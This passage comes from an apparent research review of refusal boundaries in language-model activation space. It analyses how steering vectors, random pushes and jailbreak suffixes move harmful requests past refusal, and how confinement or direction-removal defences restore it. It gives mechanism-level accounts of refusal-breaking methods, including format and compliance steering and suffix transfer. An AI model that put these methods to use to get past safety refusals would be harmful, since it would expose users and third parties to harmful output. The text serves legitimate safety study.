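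As steering strength increased, refusals of harmful requests rose to a peak at strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5, then collapsed to nearly zero. XSTest contains harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Near the peak, the 4B model refused 95% of the harmful requests in XSTest, up from 69% without steering, and 52% of the harmless ones, up from 3%.

He et al. attribute the collapse to steering so strong that it disrupts the model's reasoning, so it probably does not mean the model had become willing to help. Because they scored replies by looking for stock phrases, the falling half of the curve cannot show whether the activations ever crossed back over the refusal boundary.

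Curves can also reverse when steering is used to reduce refusal. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) steered along concepts that suppress refusal and measured refusal scores at 18 strengths on 200 harmful requests. For some concepts, the average score fell and then rose again as steering strengthened, more often in Llama and Ministral models than in Qwen. This may be because strong steering pushes activations outside the range the model normally processes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that, in general, too little steering fails to change behaviour and too much degrades performance.

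A single logistic curve may fit the results near the boundary, but it can't describe these reversals. It predicts that refusal will level off at high strengths, which did not always happen in these experiments. A thickness measurement should therefore use only strengths at which the model still writes coherent text.

### Why a smooth average can hide sharp switches

Even on the coherent part of a curve, sharp switches can average out to a gradual rise, as in the earlier example of evenly spread margins. Suppose instead that each request flips from compliance to refusal at its own exact strength, and that these strengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The share refused passes 10% at 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and 90% at 1.28 above it, so the group's 10–90% width is 2 × 1.28 × 2, or about 5.1, even though each request's width is zero.

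The example extends to requests that switch gradually. Let σ be the standard deviation of the requests' midpoints, the strengths at which each is as likely to be refused as answered. Let τ measure how gradual each request's own curve is, so that its 10–90% width is 2.56τ. If both follow normal curves, then

group width = 2.56 √(σ² + τ²)

| Spread of midpoints, σ | Gradualness of each request, τ | Width for each request | Width for the group |
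|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Three of the four rows have the same group width, and the fourth differs by less than most experiments could detect. A group curve therefore gives only an upper limit on how gradual the individual switches are.

Sampling each request repeatedly would distinguish the cases. At the strength where the model refuses half the time across the group, it always refuses half of the requests in the first row and never refuses the other half, whereas in the last row it refuses every request about half the time.

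This test does not work with greedy decoding, which He and colleagues used, because each request's measured refusal rate can then only be 0 or 1. Any smoothness in their curves comes from differences between requests, so the curves don't show how gradually the refusal probability changes for any single request.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports unequal margins, which are one reason to expect large differences between requests. Finlayson and colleagues also found that steering a model from English to Chinese worked better when they set the strength separately for each activation, using just enough to move it into the target basin, than when they used one strength throughout. That result isn't about refusal, but it shows that the right strength for one activation can be wrong for another.

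### Separating discrimination from the threshold

A higher refusal rate can mean that a model distinguishes harmful requests better or simply that it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. It imagines that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones refused. With z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

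d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first measure, d′ (d-prime), is the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless request, in units of their spread. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A lower c means the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used these measures to study models that accept both images and text. They sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones, with and without a blank white image. They tested 17 models in 22 settings, because five of the models ran with reasoning both on and off.

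In Qwen3-VL-2B, the image raised the refusal rate from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones. The model refused more readily (c fell from −0.52 to about −1.25) but distinguished the two kinds of request less well (d′ fell from 1.53 to 1.19). Testing only harmful requests would make the model seem safer, because it would miss the added refusals of harmless ones.

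The image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and more lenient in seven. It clearly changed d′ in 11 settings, lowering it in eight and raising it in three. The threshold changed more than d′ in 16 of the 22. The threshold shift was unusually clean in a version of LLaVA-1.5, where refusals fell from 61.8% to 29.3% on harmful requests and from 20.9% to 4.8% on harmless ones, while d′ changed by only 0.01.

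A shift in c could mean that the boundary moved or that the requests did, because the refusal rates depend only on their relative position. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B by intervening on the activation of the last input token at layer 18 of 36. Adding the average activation change caused by the image to harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100. Subtracting it from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. A random change of the same size had no clear effect. So roughly half of the image's effect in this model comes from moving the requests' activations at that one token toward refusal.

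System prompts also act mainly on the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, including instructions to refuse unsafe requests, to answer directly and to ask for clarification. The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. All 13 models had a lower c under prompts that stressed refusing (0.30 on average) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.55).

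For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this difference would raise the refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones. The evidence is weaker for the three proprietary models in the study, since Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each on only 28 to 30 requests.

Neither measure gives the thickness of the boundary, although thickness affects both. Suppose requests have positions along the refusal direction with standard deviation σ in each group, and the boundary has gradualness τ as before. Then

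d′ = (harmful mean − harmless mean) / √(σ² + τ²)

c = (boundary position − midpoint of the two means) / √(σ² + τ²)

With the means 6 units apart and σ = 2, a perfectly sharp boundary gives a d′ of 3. Making the boundary gradual, with τ = 2, lowers d′ to 2.1. Keeping the boundary sharp but raising σ to 2.8 has the same effect. A low d′ may therefore come from a gradual boundary, widely scattered requests, or two groups that lie close together.

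*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to act, comes closer to measuring a boundary because it gives each question an evidence score and plots how often the model answers yes against that score. The curve's slope corresponds to sensitivity (d′) and its crossing point to the criterion (c). For refusal, the equivalent plot would show refusal probability against position along the refusal direction. But if the curve pooled many requests, its slope would still reflect differences between them as well as the sharpness of the boundary.

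### Measuring thickness one request at a time

No published study appears to have measured how thick the refusal boundary is in activation space for individual requests, such as the distance over which refusal falls from 90% to 10%. Several studies measure related quantities instead.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest steering strength at which each of hundreds of sparse autoencoder features raised the average refusal rate over 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. In the 2B version of Gemma 2, 88 of 100 features at layer 20 reached this target, mostly at strengths of 2, 3 or 5. These results show where the average refusal rate starts to rise, but not how wide a range of strengths the rise covers. The strengths are also probably too high, because the phrase-based classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals, so the true rate had to rise by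 more than 10 points for the measured rate to rise by 10.

Other studies work with individual requests but measure only text. *Furina* (2026) samples several replies to each query and reports a band of queries with intermediate compliance rates instead of a crisp boundary. Such a band, like mixed outcomes across rewordings, could come from a thick boundary or from many requests close to a thin one.

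Rewording requests has a similar problem. The dataset in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) has 300 requests at five levels of harm, each in at least three wordings. With one reply to each of three wordings, a request's refusal rate can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, which is too coarse to find where the rate reaches 10% and 90%. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, rewording reversed more than 20% of refusals for some kinds of text, such as ransomware notes, but none for executable malware. Nobody knows how far each rewording moved the activation, so a high reversal rate could mean that the activations started near the boundary or that the rewordings moved them a long way.

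To measure the switch directly, an experimenter would fix one request, one layer and one direction, then sample many replies at each of a series of strengths. At 100 replies for each of 20 strengths, this would take 2,000 replies per request, and the uncertainty on a refusal rate of 90% would be about 3 percentage points. The first-token refusal score from Arditi and colleagues would take much less computation, but it misses refusals that come later in a reply, so for some models the experimenter would still have to sample full replies near the boundary.

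## What random and unrelated steering vectors do to refusal

Most of the experiments so far steered activations along directions that researchers chose for their effect on refusal. Developers also steer models for other reasons, such as changing their tone or making them reply in a fixed format, and this steering also moves the activations of harmful requests. Whether the model still refuses these requests depends on how far their activations lie from the refusal boundary in directions with no obvious connection to refusal.

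### Random vectors and sparse autoencoder features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon families. Some vectors pointed in random directions, and others were sparse autoencoder features for Llama 3.1 8B, which are supposed to correspond to recognisable concepts. They added each vector at every token of the request and reply except special template tokens. They set its length to c times the average length of the activations at that layer, with c between 0.25 and 2.

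Without steering, the models complied with none of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The average over 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests was 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B at c = 0.75 and 3.8% in Qwen2.5 7B at c = 0.5. Llama complied most often with requests involving fraud (13%) and least often with those involving sexual content or economic harm (0.1% each).

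Stronger steering could increase compliance more. On a single request for bomb-making instructions, Llama's compliance reached 18% at c = 2, while Falcon3 7B's peaked at 3% at c = 0.75 and then fell as its replies became incoherent. Steering in the early or middle layers had much more effect than steering in the late layers.

Features with harmless meanings broke refusal about as often as random vectors. Of 1,000 features, 353 broke refusal on at least five requests, compared with 387 of 1,000 random vectors in the same model. The most harmful features had labels such as "brand identity" and modal verbs. The worst feature broke refusal on 35 requests, and most did so on far fewer. A feature that broke refusal in one category of harm was often hardly more likely than average to do so in another, so a developer could not screen features by testing them on a few requests.

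Incoherent replies do not explain these results, because the judge had instructions to count them as safe. When people checked 100 replies the judge had marked as harmful, they disagreed with the judge on six. But because the models started at 0% compliance, any disturbance that changed outcomes could only raise the rate.

### How far a random push travels along one direction

Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and the refusal direction has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 1/64. Adding a random steering vector of length L therefore typically moves the activation about L/64 along the refusal direction, either toward refusal or away from it.

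Fewer than one random direction in a thousand has a cosine below −0.05 with the refusal direction. It is tempting to conclude that random vectors cannot work by moving activations along it. But a long push can cover a short distance even at a very small cosine. Suppose the boundary is flat, the refusal direction meets it at a right angle, and a request has margin m, measured as a fraction of the average activation length. The share of random pushes that cross the boundary is then

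P(cross) = Φ(−64m / c)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Push length, c | Typical movement along the refusal direction | Share crossing, m = 1% | Share crossing, m = 2% | Share crossing, m = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 10% | 0.5% | under 0.001% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% | 20% | 4.4% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 37% | 26% | 5.5% |

A margin of about 2% would produce Llama's average of 4.6% at c = 0.75, and a margin of about 3% would produce its 18% on the bomb-making request at c = 2. So if harmful requests lie this close to the boundary, the refusal direction could still explain the results despite the small cosines. Testing this would require steering the same tokens in the same model along the refusal direction itself and measuring how far the activations must move to cross the boundary. The agreement is also not evidence for the refusal direction in particular, because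 the calculation gives the same shares for any other fixed direction.

Random vectors are drawn without regard to how activations vary, so the calculation for them holds even though activations vary much more in some directions than in others. This uneven variation does change the side effects. Most of a random push goes into directions in which natural activations hardly vary, so the push can carry an activation well outside the range the model normally processes.

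Unlike random vectors, vectors computed from activations tend to lie in the directions where activations vary most. If that variation had about 33 effective dimensions, near the lower end of what Reblitz-Richardson measured within ordinary text, two such vectors would have a typical cosine of about 1/√33, or 0.17. That is eleven times the value for random directions, so steering vectors made for unrelated purposes could easily overlap with the refusal direction.

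### Testing the single-direction explanation

Korznikov and colleagues reject the explanation that their vectors work just by lining up with the refusal direction. They found an average cosine of 0.027 between that direction and the 30 most harmful features, which they describe as near zero. But the average should be compared with 1/64, or 0.016, and it is larger than that. At c = 0.75, a cosine of 0.027 moves an activation along the refusal direction by 2% of its average length, which is the margin that fits Llama's results.

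The individual cosines support the team's conclusion better than the average does. The seven features the team lists as most harmful have cosines from −0.022 to 0.024, four positive and three negative. So at least three of them moved activations along the refusal direction toward more refusal, yet each still made the model comply with 25 or more requests.

The team found that most random vectors made the model comply with multiple requests it had refused. This would not happen if refusal depended on a single direction with a flat boundary, because half of the random vectors would then push toward refusal and could not make the model comply with anything it had refused.

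The poor transfer of vectors between requests is further evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction. If it did, each vector would move every request by the same amount along that direction, so a vector that broke refusal on a request with a large margin would also break it on every request with a smaller one. The team found only a weak form of this pattern, with features that worked on the most resistant categories slightly more likely to work on the others.

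Some vectors were evidently more dangerous than others across requests. Of the 1,000 features, 183 failed on all 100 requests, while one succeeded on 35. If outcomes were independent, with an average success rate of 4.6%, we would expect fewer than 10 features to fail on all 100.

Another experiment suggests that random vectors that work on one request share a component that matters for many. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each worked on the same request, then tested the average on the other 99 requests. Across models, it produced about four times as much harmful compliance as random steering. In Falcon3 7B, compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, although in Qwen2.5 32B the averaged vector did worse than random ones. Averaging cancels what the vectors do not share, so once the average is scaled back to full length, any component they all share is about √20, or 4.5,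 times as large as before. The averaged vector's success on other requests means that this component was not specific to the first one. Measuring the component's cosine with the refusal direction would show whether the two are the same.

General disruption may explain some of what remains. A push of 0.75 times the activation's length, roughly at right angles to it, makes the activation 1.25 times as long. The next layer rescales its input to a standard length, which reduces all the original signals to about 80% of their former strength, or 45% at c = 2. Any refusal signal therefore shrinks too, whichever way the random vector points. This could bring many requests closer to the boundary, where small differences between vectors would determine which requests cross it.

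The team chose strengths that did little general damage, and at c = 0.75 Llama lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, the exam-question benchmark. This rules out a general collapse, but steering could still have disturbed the model more mildly, because accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change if newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

### Vectors that overlap with the refusal direction

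The refusal direction matters much more for vectors built from activations. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness by taking the difference in mean activations between answers with the trait and answers without it. Steering with these vectors raised attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered them by up to 50 in others. The change was usually under 15 points on direct requests but often much larger with simple jailbreak templates.

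Each vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect, while the meaning of the trait did not. For example, steering toward coordination with other AI systems made the models more resistant. Under the attack with the clearest results, a template attack, this cosine accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. These percentages are rough because the p-values imply only about nine vectors per model. In the sixth model, Qwen2.5 3B, steering changed attack success too little for a test on 100 requests to show much of a pattern.

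In the Qwen models, a vector pointing against the refusal direction also reduced wrongful refusals, and one pointing along it increased them. In signal detection terms, this looks mostly like a shift in the model's threshold for refusing.

Removing a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction does not fully restore the model's safety. When Li and colleagues removed it before steering, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%. They suggest that refusal may depend on more than the one direction they removed, or that later layers may recreate the missing component from the rest of the vector.

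The strong prediction and the weak remedy are compatible even if one direction does all the damage, provided that it differs from the measured refusal direction. Call the damaging direction w, and let ρ be its cosine with the measured refusal direction r̂. Suppose the steering vectors overlap with r̂ only because they contain some of w. A vector v then has an overlap with r̂ that is always ρ times its overlap with w, so r̂ predicts the damage perfectly. But removing r̂ from v leaves most of w in place:

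v · w → (1 − ρ²)(v · w)

A 20% reduction corresponds to a ρ of about 0.45, or an angle of 63 degrees. A refusal direction at that angle to the damaging direction would predict safety loss well but would be a poor target for removal.

### Steering for harmless purposes

The vectors in the audit concerned personality and attitudes, while *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two that a developer might use to make a product more helpful. The first, built from harmless requests paired with refusing and compliant openings, made models more willing to answer. The second made them reply in JSON, a structured data format that other software can read. Both worked as intended in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. In Gemma, compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and format steering raised valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

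Both vectors also increased harmful compliance on the 400 requests in HarmBench, without any jailbreak. Compliance steering raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3. This is not very surprising, since a vector that contrasts refusing with complying is close to a refusal direction, even if it is built only from harmless requests. The JSON result is more informative because that vector concerns only the format of a reply. The JSON vector raised harmful compliance in Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%. Adding it to an automated jailbreak raised the attack success rate from 77% to 88.75%.

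Xiong and colleagues think that much of the effect comes from changes to the start of the reply. They compared the steered and unsteered models' token probabilities and found the largest differences in the first few tokens, especially in replies to harmful requests. A reply that begins with a brace or a field name already differs from the model's usual refusals, and the rest of the text tends to continue from that opening. Steering could therefore prevent a refusal without first making the model represent the request as harmless.

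The team also argues that steering makes requests look more harmless. If a linear rule with weights w separates harmful from harmless activations, adding αv changes its score by α(w · v), and a large enough change toward the harmless side moves a harmful request across the boundary. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weak. The team reports that 60.8% of harmful requests crossed under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering. However, they drew the boundary on a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional picture that tries to keep neighbouring points together but distorts distances and straight lines, so a request can cross on the map without crossing in activation space. The two percentages are also almost equal, even though compliance steering weakened refusal the most. Computing w · v directly, with a probe trained on the full activations, would be a better test.

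### Removing the safety cost

If a steering vector has a harmful component that is distinct from its useful one, an optimiser should be able to find it without using the refusal direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for one direction to remove from each steering vector. The search rewarded refusal of harmful requests, but required that the steered behaviour stay close to what the original vector produced and that refusals of harmless requests not increase. They then restored the vector to its original length.

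The steering vectors tested were for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives average attack success rates across direct requests and six kinds of attack.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
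| Learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned direction did much better than the refusal direction in all three models, including on three types of attack not used in the search. The vectors also kept most of their intended effect, between 88% and 113% on average. Refusals of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate.

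Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm steering does to safety can be separated from its benefits. The practical claim is well supported for these vectors, but the geometric one needs some qualification. Removing a purely harmful component should return a model to its unsteered attack success rate, but both Qwen models fell below it. The search rewards any increase in refusal, so the edited vectors seem to add some protection. Both constraints were also necessary. In one test on Llama, dropping them raised wrongful refusals by 50 points and reversed the intended effect on behaviour, so the useful and harmful parts of the vector must lie close together.

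Removing one direction from each steering vector was enough. In a test on Qwen2.5 7B, removing two lowered attack success slightly further but halved the intended effect, and removing four or eight lowered attack success no further than removing one. The direction to remove differed between vectors, but the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, far above chance, so they have something in common. When the team averaged the three directions and removed the result from a sycophancy vector that the search had not used, the increase in attack success fell from 10.6 to 4.7 points. A single correction for every steering vector would therefore leave a good part of the increase in place.

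### Margins away from the refusal direction

If the boundary is flat, the margin in any direction is the shortest margin divided by the cosine between that direction and the shortest path, as in the earlier comparison of Gemma's refusal curves. With the 2% margin that fits Llama's results, a push with a cosine of 0.45 would cross the boundary at 4.4% of the activation's length, while a typical random push away from refusal would cross at 1.3 times that length. Pushes toward refusal would never cross. If this model is right, harmful requests are well protected against most small random changes, but a vector built from activations can overcome refusal at a fraction of the strength a random one needs.

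Most random vectors broke refusal on some requests, and different vectors often worked on different requests, which suggests that the real boundary is less orderly. Li and Kasneci's results for Llama 3.1 8B allow a more direct check because they steered along each vector in both directions. For direct requests, a strength of 1.5 raised attack success by 24.4 points and a strength of −1.5 lowered it by 0.3, as expected if the boundary were flat. Under an automated attack called AutoDAN, the same two strengths raised it by 29.9 and 23.6 points. These are averages over three vectors, and two vectors with opposite effects could produce the same pattern. But all three reduced wrongful refusals when added, so they probably point to the same side of the boundary. For requests inside a jailbreak prompt, steering in either direction therefore seems able to cross the boundary, either because the boundary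 curves around these requests or because any strong push disrupts what is left of the refusal signal.

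## What jailbreak prompts do to a request's position

Steering experiments change a model's activations directly, but most attackers can change only the text of a prompt. A jailbreak prompt still changes the activations, because the model computes them from that text. If the refusal boundary explains why jailbreaks work, a successful jailbreak should move a harmful request's activations across it, and moving them back should restore the refusal.

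### Where jailbroken requests land

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) mapped this movement in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* using 32,507 prompts, while earlier studies had typically used about 100. The prompts were harmless instructions, harmful requests, and jailbreak prompts from seven methods, including automated searches for suffixes and templates, rewriting by a second language model, and disguising words as text art. For each prompt, they recorded the last token's activation at every layer of Vicuna 7B, an older chat model with no dedicated safety training.

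The position of jailbreak prompts depended on sample size. On a map of the first layer with 100 prompts of each kind, most jailbreak prompts fell on the harmless side of a straight dividing line. With 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts, half of the jailbreak prompts fell among the harmful ones.

Gao and colleagues' main maps use multidimensional scaling, which reduces the data to two dimensions while preserving the distances between points as closely as possible. Harmful and harmless requests overlapped in most layers. Jailbreak prompts moved out of the harmful cluster and formed separate regions, with the largest shifts in the early and middle layers. The team therefore proposes that the requests a model refuses lie inside a closed region, whose edge they call the safety boundary, and that a jailbreak can succeed by moving a request out of that region in any direction.

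A two-dimensional map is weak evidence for this shape, because groups that overlap on the map may be separate in the full space. In the Ouro models, for example, linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. The team also tested the idea by moving the activations of harmful requests a distance r in a random direction û:

a → a + r û

With no shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the requests. This share fell as the size of the shift, r, grew, mostly within a limited range, such as 10 to 20 units at the first layer. The team estimates the distance to the boundary as the value of r where the curve is steepest. This distance increased with depth, which they interpret as the region getting larger. But activations also grow with depth, so the region may be no larger relative to them.

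If the boundary were flat, half of all random shifts would point toward refusal, so the resisted share could not fall much below 50%. Only a fall well below 50% would be evidence of a closed region, and shifts large enough to make replies incoherent might also cause such a fall. The curve also does not suggest an especially thin boundary, because a drop between 10 and 20 units is two thirds as wide as the distance to its midpoint. Some of that width, however, must come from differences between requests and between random directions.

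### Confining activations to the harmful region

Gao and colleagues then built a defence that keeps activations from leaving the region. It adjusts each coordinate x of an activation separately:

x → μ + α tanh(β(x − μ))

Here μ is the average coordinate value at that layer across 400 harmful requests. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so no coordinate can end up more than α away from μ. If αβ is close to 1, coordinates near μ hardly change. An automated search chose α, β and the layers, rewarding settings that blocked one kind of suffix attack while changing few layers. It chose layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna 7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama 2 7B.

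The table gives the share of attacks that failed, on 50 harmful requests.

| Attack family | Vicuna 7B, no defence | Vicuna 7B, confined | Llama 2 7B, no defence | Llama 2 7B, confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes from automated search | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Templates from automated search | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| Rewriting by another model | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| Nested fiction | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

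Confinement blocked many attacks of kinds that the search had not used. It did so without making Vicuna's replies to ordinary instructions worse, as their average quality score went from 3.28 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. These results give better evidence than the maps do that the movement of activations helps jailbreaks succeed.

Vicuna's results also show that the explanation is incomplete. Before the defence, less than 40% of the jailbreak activations lay in the harmful region, and afterwards all of them did. Yet 42% of the nested-fiction attacks and 56% of the template attacks still succeeded, so being in that region is not enough to make Vicuna refuse. The paper's headline success rate for the defence is over 98%, but the four rates for Vicuna, the model the team used to map the boundary, average about 70%. Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker result to Vicuna's lack of safety training,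 which would leave its boundary unclear.

The defence is also an imprecise test because it limits extreme values in every direction. A more precise test would compress activations just as strongly around a different centre and check whether refusal still returned.

### One route or several

If different jailbreaks move activations in the same way, reversing the movement of one kind should also block the others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this with jailbreak vectors. Each vector is the average difference between a model's activations on requests with one kind of jailbreak and on the same requests without it. Subtracting the vector for one kind made other kinds less effective, even those with little similarity in meaning. They suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism.

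The results also fit a weaker explanation, in which each kind of jailbreak moves activations mostly in its own direction but also somewhat away from refusal. Subtracting any of the vectors would then push every request toward refusal, whatever else the jailbreaks do.

The team suggests that jailbreaks may share a common mechanism of weakening the model's harmfulness signal, and found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced it. In the paper's 2024 version, however, the team described the study as correlational, and the size of the reduction did not track how often an attack succeeded. This mismatch is unsurprising if recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate signals.

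In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) ran six attacks on 200 harmful requests and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting activations and the refusal direction, averaged across layers. All six attacks reduced the similarity, by up to 83%. Ablating the direction in four models also sharply raised attack success. Coalson and Hong conclude that many different attacks can exploit a single point of failure.

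Cosine similarity can fall because an activation's component along the refusal direction shrinks or because the activation grows in other directions, so the 83% is not a share of the distance to the boundary. The figure also doesn't compare successful attempts with failed ones. Five of the six attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time on Llama 2 7B, so if they also weaken the refusal component in that model, the reduction is usually too small to prevent refusal.

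Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found evidence against a single mechanism behind jailbreaks. They made 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods on each of five models, then trained probes to predict from the prompt's last activation whether an attempt would succeed. On methods seen in training, accuracy was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Ministral model with little safety training. When the team used probes to guide changes to activations, non-linear probes shifted compliance more reliably than linear ones, which suggests that a linear direction misses some of what affects compliance.

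A probe trained on one type of jailbreak may fail to detect another, even when a vector derived from the first type counteracts both. This can happen when the two attacks reduce refusal in the same way but differ in their other effects. Suppose a role-play attack lowers the refusal component by 5 units and raises an unrelated component p by 8, while a suffix attack lowers refusal by 5 and raises another component q by 8. A probe trained on role-play could rely on p and would then miss the suffix attack, but subtracting the role-play vector would add 5 units of refusal in both cases.

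### Predicting success from position

Predicting which attacks succeed from measurements of position is a stronger test of the geometric explanation. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, using suffixes of meaningless text found by automated search. For each of four models, they took 100 suffixes made for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

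Let a be the activation at the end of the request alone, a′ the activation with the suffix, and r the refusal direction. The team computed three quantities for each pair:

start = a · r

push = a · r − a′ · r

sideways shift = length of the part of a′ − a at right angles to r

They then fitted a logistic regression that accounted for some requests being easier to jailbreak and some suffixes being more effective. The table shows the change in the log-odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. The last row shows the share of variation that the three quantities and their interactions explain.

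| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Push, the movement along the refusal direction, was the most consistent predictor of jailbreak success. One extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen and about 3 in Llama 3.2. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction had a much weaker effect, and the sign of that effect differed between models. Similarity in meaning between the original and the new request explained at most 5% of the variation.

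The starting position alone predicted success only in Vicuna, but it mattered in three of the four models once the regression included push. This makes sense if success depends on the activation's final position, which is the starting position minus the push. Suppose a suffix moves most requests to about the same final position. The starting position alone would then not predict success, but among requests that receive the same push, those that started deeper in the refusing region would also end up deeper. A request's original margin would then be a poor guide to its vulnerability. This reading is tentative, because each model has only 100 starting positions. The starting position is also not quite a margin, because the regression does not locate the boundary.

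The team did not calculate thickness, but the coefficients allow a rough estimate. For push, the earlier formula for a logistic curve (2 ln 9 divided by the slope) gives a 10–90% width of 1.4 standard deviations in Qwen, 1.3 in Vicuna, 1.2 in Llama 2 and 4.1 in Llama 3.2. Ordinary differences between suffixes can therefore move a request most of the way from near-certain refusal to near-certain compliance in the first three models. The true widths are probably smaller, because anything the regression leaves out makes the switch look more gradual. The overestimate may be largest for Llama 3.2, where the three quantities explain the least.

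### Small margins, sharp boundaries and few directions

A sharp boundary need not be close to a request, as the earlier worked example showed, so sharpness alone does not make a model easy to jailbreak. The regression supports explaining jailbreak success by how far suffixes move requests, and it is consistent with both thin and moderately thick boundaries.

A gradual boundary has a different weakness, because an attacker can try the same prompt again. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models and found that repeated sampling could produce unsafe replies after an initial refusal, which they describe as probabilistic suppression of unsafe behaviour. Such prompts must lie where the probability of refusal is clearly below 100%, which would be rare if every boundary were very thin. The study also shows that comparing success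 rates between papers is of little use, because the rates can depend heavily on the scoring method. Attacks in low-resource languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when scored by phrase matching and 2.7% when scored by a language model.

The number of directions that refusals depend on matters most for attacks that work on many requests. If refusing fraud and refusing violence depended on unrelated directions, a suffix that suppressed one refusal would usually leave the other in place. In Qwen2.5 3B, suffixes often worked on requests they were not made for, as expected if a common direction controlled most refusals. In Llama 3.2 1B they seldom did, which could mean that its refusals depend on more directions or that its margins are larger.

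### Restoring refusal with a few changes

Averages over thousands of prompts may hide that different jailbreaks succeed for different reasons. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) therefore looked for the smallest set of changes that would undo a single jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, starts from a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It matches the tokens of the two prompts, stretching or shortening the original where necessary. It then replaces small parts of the jailbreak's activations with the corresponding parts of the original's.

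Each change affects one token along one sparse autoencoder feature. To choose it, LOCA measures the mismatch D between the two prompts' probabilities for the first token of the reply. For a feature direction v, it estimates the effect of a replacement as

change in D ≈ (∇D · v) × ((h_original − h_jailbreak) · v)

To estimate how much a replacement would reduce the mismatch, LOCA combines how fast the mismatch changes along v with how far the replacement would move the activation. It makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates the estimates and repeats.

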